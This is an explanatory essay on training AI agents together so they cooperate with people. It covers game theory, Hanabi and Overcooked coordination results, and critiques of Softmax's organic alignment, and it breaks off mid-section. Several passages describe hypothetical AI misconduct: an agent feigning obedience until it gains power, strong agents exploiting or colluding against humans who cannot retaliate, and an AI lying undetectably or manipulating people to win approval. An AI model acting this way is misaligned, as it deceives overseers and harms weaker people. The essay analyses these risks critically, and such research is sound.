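# Training AI agents together so that they learn to coexist and cooperate with people

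## Games, learning agents and human feedback: the basic concepts

In multi-agent training, each artificial intelligence (AI) system's results depend on other participants, some or all of which are also learning. Researchers who favour it hope to produce systems that can share work with people and handle conflicts of interest with them. Developers still usually train a system by itself and treat everyone else, human or machine, as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes this as normal practice for agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and gives an example of what can go wrong. Many web crawlers were competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

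Agents that learn to cooperate with each other in training will not necessarily cooperate with people. It is harder to tell whether they will when the people cannot retaliate. The terms used to study this question come partly from machine learning and partly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Learning alone and learning in company

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward than usual. The aim is to maximise the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between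 0 and 1.

A delivery robot learning to get down an empty hospital corridor faces the same corridor every day, so whatever worked yesterday still works. If a second robot is learning there too, it is a co-player (any other participant in the same game, human or artificial) and forms part of the first robot's environment. Its behaviour changes as it learns, so a move that was safe yesterday may cause a collision today. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this non-stationarity. An agent can't average these changes out like random noise, because they come from a learning process with its own structure.

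The simplest approach is naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward as if the other agents' behaviour were fixed. The main alternative is opponent shaping, which is training that takes account of how an agent's actions change what its co-players learn.

### Markov games and equilibrium

The standard model for all this is the Markov game. At each step the game is in some state s. The n players choose their actions at the same time, giving a joint action **a** = (a¹, …, aⁿ). Player j then receives the reward rʲ(s, **a**), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**). If player j follows the policy πʲ, its expected return is

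Jʲ(π¹, …, πⁿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rʲ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ].

The brackets on the left contain every player's policy, but player j controls only its own. With a single player, the model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. In many games, including most card games, players see only part of the state.

The reward functions determine the type of game. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Most real situations fall in between and are called mixed-motive games. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

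An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating alone. Write π⁻ʲ for the policies of everyone except j. Then the policies π\* form an equilibrium if, for every player j and every alternative policy πʲ,

Jʲ(πʲ\*, π⁻ʲ\*) ≥ Jʲ(πʲ, π⁻ʲ\*).

Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games, proved that an equilibrium exists in the two-player zero-sum case, and Fink later extended the result to many players with any mix of interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. But an equilibrium can be bad for every player, and learning agents may never reach one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no process of adjusting strategies that meets a few basic requirements is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game.

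### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a small game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each deciding whether to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are traditionally called the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

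| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. This game is the smallest case of a social dilemma, a situation where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

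Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each round there is another with probability δ, which plays the same mathematical role as the discount factor γ. Suppose also that both players use the harshest possible retaliation, a strategy now called grim trigger. Each player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. John Nash described this strategy in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

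Does it pay to cheat such a partner? A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, for an expected total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who cheats gets T once. After that the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each further round brings P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

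δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can therefore hold if δ, the chance of another round, is at least one half. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25.

The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula because the derivation assumes each player is certain that the other is playing grim trigger. A player with doubts should care a good deal about S. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also gives the condition for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or defect forever. With the payoffs above, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. People seem to have such doubts. In Andres's laboratory experiments, they cooperated more when S was higher, even when they could exchange messages, although messages raised cooperation overall.

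This argument depends entirely on the threat of retaliation. Against someone who cannot retaliate, or who never finds out about the defection, a defector collects 5 in every round while a cooperator collects 3, so defection earns more whatever the value of δ. If an agent cooperates only because cheating has lowered its reward in the past, it has no reason, on this calculation, to treat such a person well.

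### Too many equilibria

Above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium. So are two players who always defect, since neither gains by cooperating alone. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can be in equilibrium at any rate of mutual cooperation, from never to always. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria they will reach.

That difficulty arises even when nobody has a motive to cheat. For example, when the two robots in the corridor head towards each other, each can keep to its own left or its own right, and they get past if both keep left or both keep right.

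| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both keeping left is an equilibrium, both keeping right is another, and the payoffs favour neither. (Where the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, they face a bargaining problem as well.)

Self-play means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. Robots that train this way will settle on one side and score a perfect 1. A second training run, from a different random start, may settle on the other side. Cross-play tests agents with partners from separate training runs. The average score then falls to 0.5, because half of the pairs collide. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same example. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without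 practising together first.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because their optimal strategies are interchangeable. An agent that has learned one optimal way to play poker against a single opponent loses nothing if an optimal opponent has learned another. The superhuman results of self-play in chess, Go and poker are therefore a poor guide to how well agents trained this way will do with partners.

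Agents trained through self-play can cooperate poorly with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Each pair had developed its own code for hints. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

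Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training, so that a code that relies on particular colours stops working. Adding it to the same method raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and a version with one further training aid reached 22.07. They then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, and the players were not experts. However, the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, more than twice its average with people. Cross-play is an easy first check, but a high score with such similar agents is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

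### Conventions, norms and sanctions

Keeping right in a corridor is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that people keep to because others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform given that the others do, and some other regularity would have served as well. Lewis also required that all of this be common knowledge in the group. Machine-learning researchers use the term less strictly. *ConventionPlay* (2026), for instance, uses it for any feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, to let them coordinate, a definition that covers Hanabi codes.

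A norm is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour that members of a group enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from conventions by whether self-interest is enough to make people comply when they expect others to. A driver who knows that everyone else keeps right has a selfish reason to keep right too, whereas a player who knows that everyone else cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma gains 2 points by defecting. A norm of cooperation therefore needs more than the expectation that others will comply, and it is often supported by a sanction, a penalty that others impose for breaking the norm. With the payoffs above, a fine of more than 2 points would be enough if it followed every defection, since defecting against a cooperator would then earn less than the 3 points for cooperating.

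Philosophers disagree about how conventions differ from norms. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms because people resent those who break them. Margaret Gilbert replied that this describes only a tendency, and that conventions by their nature concern what people ought to do. Fear of penalties does not fully explain why people comply with norms. They often comply even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which is the situation where the repeated-game argument for cooperation fails.

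### Learning from people

An agent that trains only with other agents cannot find out which conventions and norms people have, so it needs data from people to learn them.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate recorded human play, without using a reward. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the model's policy π by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. The resulting clone picks up human habits, including mistakes, and can play very badly in situations that the records don't cover. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use clones as test partners in place of real people, because tests with people are costly. Clones are imperfect substitutes, since a person whom a partner has just let down may change tactics, but a clone will do so only if it has learned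 such reactions from the records.

Human feedback covers people's ratings, choices, corrections or votes when developers use them as a training signal. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer x a score r(x). A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

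1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, typically with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

The rater usually judges one assistant's answers to one person. As a Markov game, this has a single learning player and often a single move. How another agent might respond, or how the answer might harm a third party, affects the reward only if the rater happens to think of it. People could also rate the conduct of a whole group of agents. A different approach, the assistance game, makes the person a player too. The person and the AI share a goal, but at the start only the person knows what it is.

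## The proposal to align AI by training agents together, and its research agenda

Some researchers want to go further than the assistance game and train many agents together, with people joining at some stage, so that each agent must learn to live with others to do well. They see this as a way to align AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse.

### Why train agents in groups?

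Companies already run teams of AI agents, and most of these teams answer to a single owner. But agents with different owners are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure, according to *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a call for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation. Making each agent safe separately doesn't prevent bad outcomes when they interact. When a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, for example, each may do exactly what its owner wants, and the two can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma that leaves both owners worse off.

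The next step in the argument is that an agent training alone has little chance to learn reciprocity, negotiation or rule-following. If nobody else in its environment learns, breaking a promise has no later consequences for the agent, because nobody trusts it less the next time. Language models are trained on a lot of text about promises, but that may not be enough. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that models became much better at coding once developers trained them on tasks with checkable results, and social reasoning may need similar practice. This argument is easy to overstate, because text written by people who keep their promises teaches a lot about reciprocity, and human feedback rewards helpful behaviour. It is less clear whether those lessons hold when cooperating puts the agent at a disadvantage.

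Supporters point to humans, who became social by living in groups. Part of the usual explanation is reciprocity, in which self-interested individuals help those who help them and so achieve more together than they could alone. The best-known models of reciprocity are simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, consider such rules too inflexible to explain human cooperation. Their model adds theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want.

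But group life does not reliably make creatures kind. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on an article by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, describes natural selection as brutally competitive. On this view, selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and altruism evolves only under certain conditions, such as kinship or repeated dealings. People have also cooperated to make war on other groups. So the human precedent supports only the claim that group life can produce cooperation under some conditions. Researchers would have to find out which conditions matter and build them into training.

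Supporters conclude from these steps that agents should train in groups whose members remember, bargain and enforce rules. This also assumes that what agents learn from each other will carry over to their dealings with people. It might not, because people are slower than AI agents and may one day be much weaker.

### The first safety argument, and its warning

*Multi-agent safety* (2020), an early essay on the subject by Richard Ngo, warned about multi-agent training as much as it argued for it. Ngo thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human abilities, might arise in large simulated worlds of interacting agents. There, the agents keep setting each other harder problems, much as a Go program does when it plays itself. Researchers call this a multi-agent autocurriculum.

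Ngo gives the example of agents that compete to gather virtual food. Although they are rewarded only for food, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions to get more of it. Developers would want those skills rather than the food itself.

The agents could pick up motives in the same way. Gathering resources and building coalitions are useful in almost any group, so long training could turn them into lasting goals. Suppose developers then briefly train such an agent to run a company, where it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent could drop the old goal, or it could infer that the best way to get resources in the long run is to act obedient until it has more power. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive at first. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one further inference, while the first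 requires removing a goal that training has reinforced many times.

Ngo proposed adding human instructions to the simulated world, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want, because otherwise an agent could collect the reward while following some other motive. Their purpose is to teach obedience itself, so they don't have to resemble anything people want done in reality.

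One reader objected that agents who already cared about survival and resources might learn obedience merely as a means to both. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped to reduce it by starting obedience training early, perhaps 20% of the way through, and training for the company job only at 99%. Another reader pointed out that an agent might obey only because disobedient agents die in the simulation. Outside the simulation, it would have nothing to fear from disobeying, like a defector whose partner cannot retaliate.

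### From one owner and one agent to many of each

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation and distinguish cases by whether one person or many delegate to one AI system or many. Alignment research had mostly dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that solving the one-person, one-system case could leave the many-to-many case dangerous, since systems that each serve their owner faithfully can do harm through their combined effects.

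Later in 2020 Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues set out a research field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They organised it around four capacities. Two delivery firms whose agents share one loading bay would need all of them:

| Capacity | What it means | At the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting what others will do, and inferring what they want and believe | Working out whether the other firm's lorry is really in a hurry |
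| Communication | Exchanging information, even with someone who may have a reason to mislead | Telling the other agent about a delay and having it believe the message |
| Commitment | Making promises or threats that others have grounds to believe | Paying a deposit that the firm loses if its lorry overstays |
| Institutions | Creating shared rules, norms and organisations | Setting up a booking system with penalties |

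Conflicts of interest make each capacity harder to achieve. If both firms wanted the same schedule, honest messages would be enough and nobody would need a deposit.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Jesse Clifton, 2020) focuses on how such conflicts turn destructive. It draws on a puzzle from the study of war. Fighting harms both sides, so two rational sides should both prefer some settlement to a fight that ends in the same division of what they are fighting over. They may still fight because neither trusts the other to keep to a settlement, or because each exaggerates its strength to get better terms. AI agents could have both problems.

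In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché turned part of this agenda into algorithms. In their setup, several parties each choose a learning program to act for them. Each program tries to maximise a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the whole group, and punishes its counterpart if it detects a departure from the scheme. The aim is for the choice of programs to be an equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by switching to a different program on its own. Because the scheme relies on punishment, it offers little to a party that cannot punish others.

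Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, add that AI agents differ in some ways from the players in traditional game theory, which creates both opportunities and difficulties. For example, a developer can make exact copies of a program, and one program may be able to read another's code before deciding what to do, while people cannot inspect each other's intentions in this way.

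By 2025 researchers had shifted their emphasis toward cataloguing what can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguished three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, like the two robots that collide in a corridor. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other. In collusion, some parties cooperate at the expense of others. Collusion is a problem for the whole proposal, because training agents to cooperate may also make them better at colluding.

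The Cooperative AI Foundation issued the 2026 call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It offers up to $10 million in total, and applications closed that August. The funders want methods for analysing how large groups of agents behave, infrastructure that lets agents deal with each other safely, and ways to monitor and control networks of agents as they grow. They name the report by Hammond and colleagues and two other recent agendas as inspiration. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme is meant to let agents make secure contracts without a middleman.

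These priorities mostly concern agents already in use. How to train cooperative agents is a smaller part of the agenda than it was in 2020, but it is still included. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, an entry on a grant-listing site, lists incentives for AI agents to cooperate, and tests of the capabilities that matter for cooperation, among the fund's priority areas.

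Taken together, the agendas raise questions that experiments could answer:

- Do agents that cooperate with their training partners also cooperate with agents from other training runs, and with people?
- When an agent works out what a co-player wants, does it use the knowledge to help or to exploit?
- Will an agent keep a promise when breaking it would pay, and can others check in advance that it will?
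- If two agents have different ideas of a fair split, do they reach a deal or do both lose?
- Can a group of agents learn a rule by seeing others punished, and will it enforce the rule against its strongest member?
- Can people detect collusion from the messages and actions of the agents involved?
- Do cooperative habits survive later training for a job that rewards individual success?
- Does an agent still cooperate when the other party cannot retaliate, or will never find out?

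An agent could do well on most of this list and fail the last question. A strategic agent has good reason to learn about its partners, bargain well and keep promises to anyone who can punish it.

### Softmax and organic alignment

The research lab Softmax has made the most ambitious version of the proposal. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, founded it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, calls the lab's aim organic alignment. According to the lab, individuals who depend on each other can come to share an overarching goal, the healthy development and flourishing of their group, without all wanting the same things from day to day. A liver cell and a muscle cell, for example, do different work, but both serve the organism. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs,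 families and nations.

The lab contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, its term for systems in which a person or a set of rules controls the AI. Softmax argues that such a system works until the rules or the person in charge turn out to be wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent. Control would therefore be most reliable for weak AI, which needs it least. An organically aligned agent would instead keep adjusting to those around it, and would get better at this as it became more intelligent. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an interview on the Complex Systems podcast, Shear describes the goal as AI systems that genuinely care for their local communities.

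Softmax runs multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds, where agents first have to learn to align with each other in small groups. If that works, each group is meant to become a larger agent with its own collective behaviour. These larger agents then train with each other, and the process repeats at increasing levels of complexity. By the end, the agents should be able to enter into organic alignment with humans.

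Introducing people late is a weakness of this plan. By then the agents would be highly capable and would have formed habits and conventions by adapting mostly to each other. Private codes alone made the Hanabi agents poor partners for newcomers, and Softmax's agents might have much more to unlearn.

Softmax's approach also differs less from hierarchical alignment than the lab suggests. Its developers still choose the worlds, the rewards and which agents to keep. Hierarchical methods can also adapt. In scalable oversight, for instance, AI systems help people supervise more capable AI systems, so supervision can improve as the supervised systems do.

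Another objection is that training in simulated worlds gives developers no way to make an AI follow a particular specification. A reply setting out Softmax's view agreed and said this was intentional. It argued that any written specification of good behaviour is a simplified model that will fail in circumstances its writers did not foresee, and that an AI that simply obeys people would eventually carry out a bad or careless order. On this view, the only stable arrangement is an AI that has agency and chooses to care about people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and Shear debated related questions, including whether researchers should treat advanced AI as a tool or as something with values of its own.

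But developers who give up the specification also lose the usual way of checking whether an AI has turned out as intended, so experimental evidence matters more. Softmax has published little of it. The lab's own list of its writing, *Essays and research*, contains essays but no experimental paper. The two newest essays, both by Bloomin and Shear, date from October 2026. *Origins of Trust* starts from the premise that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches to alignment, including who funds each one and where it is weakest. Softmax has also given talks, including a July 2025 technical overview of how it uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation.

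Softmax has built a platform of multiplayer games, which it calls coworlds, where people and their coding agents compete and cooperate in ranked leagues. This involves people much earlier than Softmax expected in its mission statement. It tells users that the cooperation and negotiation their agents learn there will "carry into the real world", but gives no data. To support its larger plan, it would need to show that small groups of agents come to share a goal, that they still share it when groups combine, and that the shared goal extends to people who were not part of the training.

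### What if one side is much stronger?

Most of the worry about this proposal concerns unequal power. Retaliation deters only players who have something to lose, and a much stronger player may have very little to lose.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for cooperation is δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). If T stays at 5 and R at 3, but the stronger side can manage nearly as well without the weaker one, then P, the stronger side's payoff in each round after cooperation breaks down, rises from 1 toward 3. Its threshold therefore rises from 0.5 toward 1, while the weaker side's payoffs stay the same. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of AI systems.

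| P for the stronger side | Smallest δ at which it cooperates | Average number of rounds at that δ | Its total from cheating when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 13 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 | 15 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 | 16.6 |
| 3 | None below 1 | – | 17 |

When δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points in total, whatever P is. The stronger side loses 6 points by cheating at P = 1 but gains 1.6 at P = 2.9. To remove its incentive to cheat at P = 2.9, the two sides would have to expect an average of 21 rounds together, compared with 2 at P = 1. Once P reaches 3, no value of δ below 1 is high enough to deter cheating, because the stronger side does at least as well after the relationship ends as it did before. The weaker side would still be willing to cooperate at δ = 0.5, but that doesn't stop the stronger side from cheating.

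An AI system that depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs has a low P, and P rises as machines take over those jobs. Softmax's theory has the same problem, because the lab makes mutual interdependence a condition of organic alignment. That condition would no longer hold if AI systems stopped needing people, which would happen just as they became powerful enough for alignment to matter most.

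Critics have raised the possibility that the AI systems might form a healthy whole among themselves and come to see humans as parasites on it. They were responding to *Alignment first, intelligence later*, an essay in favour of Softmax by a researcher whose work the lab has funded. They also noted that human groups, which Softmax takes as a model, have also produced Stalin and Mao. A member of a group can win its trust, rise to the top and then turn on it, and training in group life might teach an AI to do the same.

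### Can kindness survive without retaliation?

The calculation covers only agents that care about their own payoffs. People often treat the weak well without any prospect of reward, so perhaps an AI could too.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does, examines this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He starts from two human drives. One makes a person feel good when a friend feels good, which leads to compassion. The other makes a person feel good when people they like or admire think well of them, which supports pride, honesty and respect for norms. Programmers might be able to write something similar into an AI's reward function.

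Byrnes argues both sides. In the pessimistic case, Byrnes reports imagining getting caught and feeling ashamed when tempted to lie. A vastly more intelligent AI could devise lies with no realistic chance of discovery, so the prospect of getting caught would not hold it back. The desire for approval would then produce cooperation only among parties strong enough to catch and shame each other. An AI might even brainwash people into admiring it.

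The optimistic reply is that the desire for approval can turn into pride, which people can feel without an audience. Some people care how they would appear to a cartoon character, who can never catch them. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an honest disagreement. If the real motive were fear of disapproval, the disagreement would be the greater worry. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, "but it's not automatic", and that they do so only in a certain kind of setup.

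The evidence for this is thin. Besides introspection, Byrnes relies mainly on the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great though not absolute power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. Many rulers have done worse. Even so, the argument changes the goal of multi-agent training, which would have to produce agents that value treating others well. Good scores in cooperative games cannot establish that agents have this value, because a purely strategic agent would earn the same scores.

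Feedback from people does not automatically help either. Byrnes suspects that an AI seeking a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on the impression the AI makes.

Byrnes has also argued that an AI would need suitable built-in drives as well as suitable social experience. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of these attempts ended in serious injuries. The animals had plenty of social experience but lacked human social drives. Moreover, an AI that continues to learn after its release will adapt to whatever works in the real world, just as grown children often drop their parents' habits after moving away. If selfishness works better there, the effects of cooperative training may fade.

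### Cancer, coups and immune systems

In an exchange with a critic, Shear accepted that organic alignment can fail, and compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Whoever takes control at the top in a coup gets everything. Cancer starts when one part of the body stops serving the whole and grows at its expense, and the body can often contain it by reacting early. By this analogy, an AI that tries to become the single dominant power would already be cancerous. Shear also conceded that every agent has to keep aligning itself, and that any step can go wrong.

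Shear said that to keep such failures small, a group needs members that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, plus an immune system for when they fail. For AI, the immune system would presumably be other agents that notice a dangerous one and stop it.

In theory, this answers the problem of the weaker party, because someone other than the victim can punish the cheater. In the illustration above, a penalty of more than 2 points for breaking off cooperation would make cheating unprofitable at P = 3, and other AI agents could impose it on behalf of people who could not. Human societies protect children in much the same way, rather than relying on them to retaliate.

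The other agents need a reason to step in. If exploiting people benefits all of them, they may leave the offender alone or join in, and pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices high at customers' expense. The immune system must also be stronger than what it fights. Shear's critic objected that if attack is much easier than defence, the protection would be very weak and give people a false sense of security. In that case, a single failure could be as irreversible as a coup.

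The comparison with the body has its own limits, because humans and AI systems lack the genetic tie between an animal's cells. Those cells normally descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes, so most of them can pass on those genes only by helping the whole body reproduce. Partnerships between unrelated species would be a closer comparison, and they can turn into parasitism when one partner no longer benefits. Even successful forms of group life include large-scale failures. Agarwal, writing for Softmax, lists cancers and arms races among them and expects that AI agents might also learn to hide their motives faster.

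### Alignment research or capability research?

The approach may make AI more capable even if it does nothing for alignment. Ngo's food-gathering agents learn physics and coalition-building whether or not they learn to treat anyone well. Byrnes has suggested that open-ended training in complex environments seems to contribute to capability but has no particular connection to alignment. Softmax does not deny that its agents will become more capable. It describes its programme as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way", but has not yet shown that alignment does lead.

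Some of the skills that agents need to cooperate are hard to separate from their misuse. An agent that understands what people want can serve them better or manipulate them more effectively, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to study this overlap. Her project aims to develop ways to measure the capabilities that let AI systems coerce others, some of which they also need to cooperate.

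Researchers could test the capability worry by training groups in which some agents have far more computing power than others. They could measure how the strong agents treat the weak ones while the weak can still punish them, then remove the power to punish and measure again, at first without further training. Agents of similar skill that had trained alone would serve as a comparison. If group training improved the agents' bargaining but the strong began to exploit the weak as soon as they safely could, the critics would be right about that form of training. If the strong kept sharing, the next test would be to replace the weak agents with people.

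## The cooking game Overcooked: agents trained for unfamiliar human partners

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together against the clock. Researchers use a simplified version to test whether an agent can cooperate with a person it has never practised with, which is called zero-shot coordination. Both players always receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. An agent that fails in this game is unlikely to do well in settings where the players' interests conflict.

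### The game and the first experiment

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion.

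The five original kitchens make coordination hard in different ways. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, they do best by passing onions across a central counter, which few people think of right away. The other two are Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for different jobs, and Coordination Ring, a circular corridor.

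The game probably became the standard test because it is easy to use. People can learn it in a short tutorial, a single graphics chip can now simulate millions of steps a minute, and Carroll and colleagues released their code and recordings of human games. Researchers were still using the same kitchens and recordings in 2026.

Carroll and colleagues first trained agents without any human data, through self-play and in small populations of agents that learned together. These agents did very well with each other and much worse with a model of human play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop when agents were paired with agents they hadn't trained with. In the Coordination Ring layout, self-play agents averaged 287 points (about 14 soups) with copies of themselves but 41 points (about two soups) in this kind of cross-play.

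Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play works better in competitive games such as Go partly because a player gains from an opponent's mistakes but loses from a partner's. In their example of a competitive game, a program plans for a worst-case score of 3 points and gets 7 if the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the program plans on its partner helping it reach the best outcome, worth 8. If the partner does something else, both get 1, the worst result available.

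### A collision in the ring

Even without making mistakes, a competent person can fail with a self-play agent because their habits differ. In the Coordination Ring layout, for example, eight squares surround a central counter, with onions by the bottom left corner and pots by the top right. Walking between those corners takes four steps, whether clockwise or counterclockwise.

Suppose two copies of an agent have learned to walk clockwise, so they never meet head-on. They carry onions up the left side and along the top, then return down the right side and along the bottom.

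Now a person takes over from one copy, picks up an onion and sets off anticlockwise. After two steps the person is at the bottom right corner and wants to go up. The agent has just filled a pot at the top right corner and is about to move down. Both try to enter the square between them, so neither moves under the game's rules, as described in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024).

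In training, the agent's partner always walked in the same direction as the agent, so the square ahead soon cleared and the agent never had to learn to step aside. When a person blocks its way, it keeps trying to go down. Eventually the person gives up, walks two steps back to the onions and takes the four-step route round the other side. The trip takes eight steps, plus the time they spent blocking each other.

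Carroll and colleagues saw this pattern with real players. For a given part of the task, their self-play agents could usually handle only one direction of travel, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. If a person began filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, which nobody was filling.

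### Training with an imitation person

Carroll and colleagues then used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this model as its partner. The model was crude and needed an extra rule to make it move at random whenever it got stuck, but it exposed the agent to behaviour closer to a human's.

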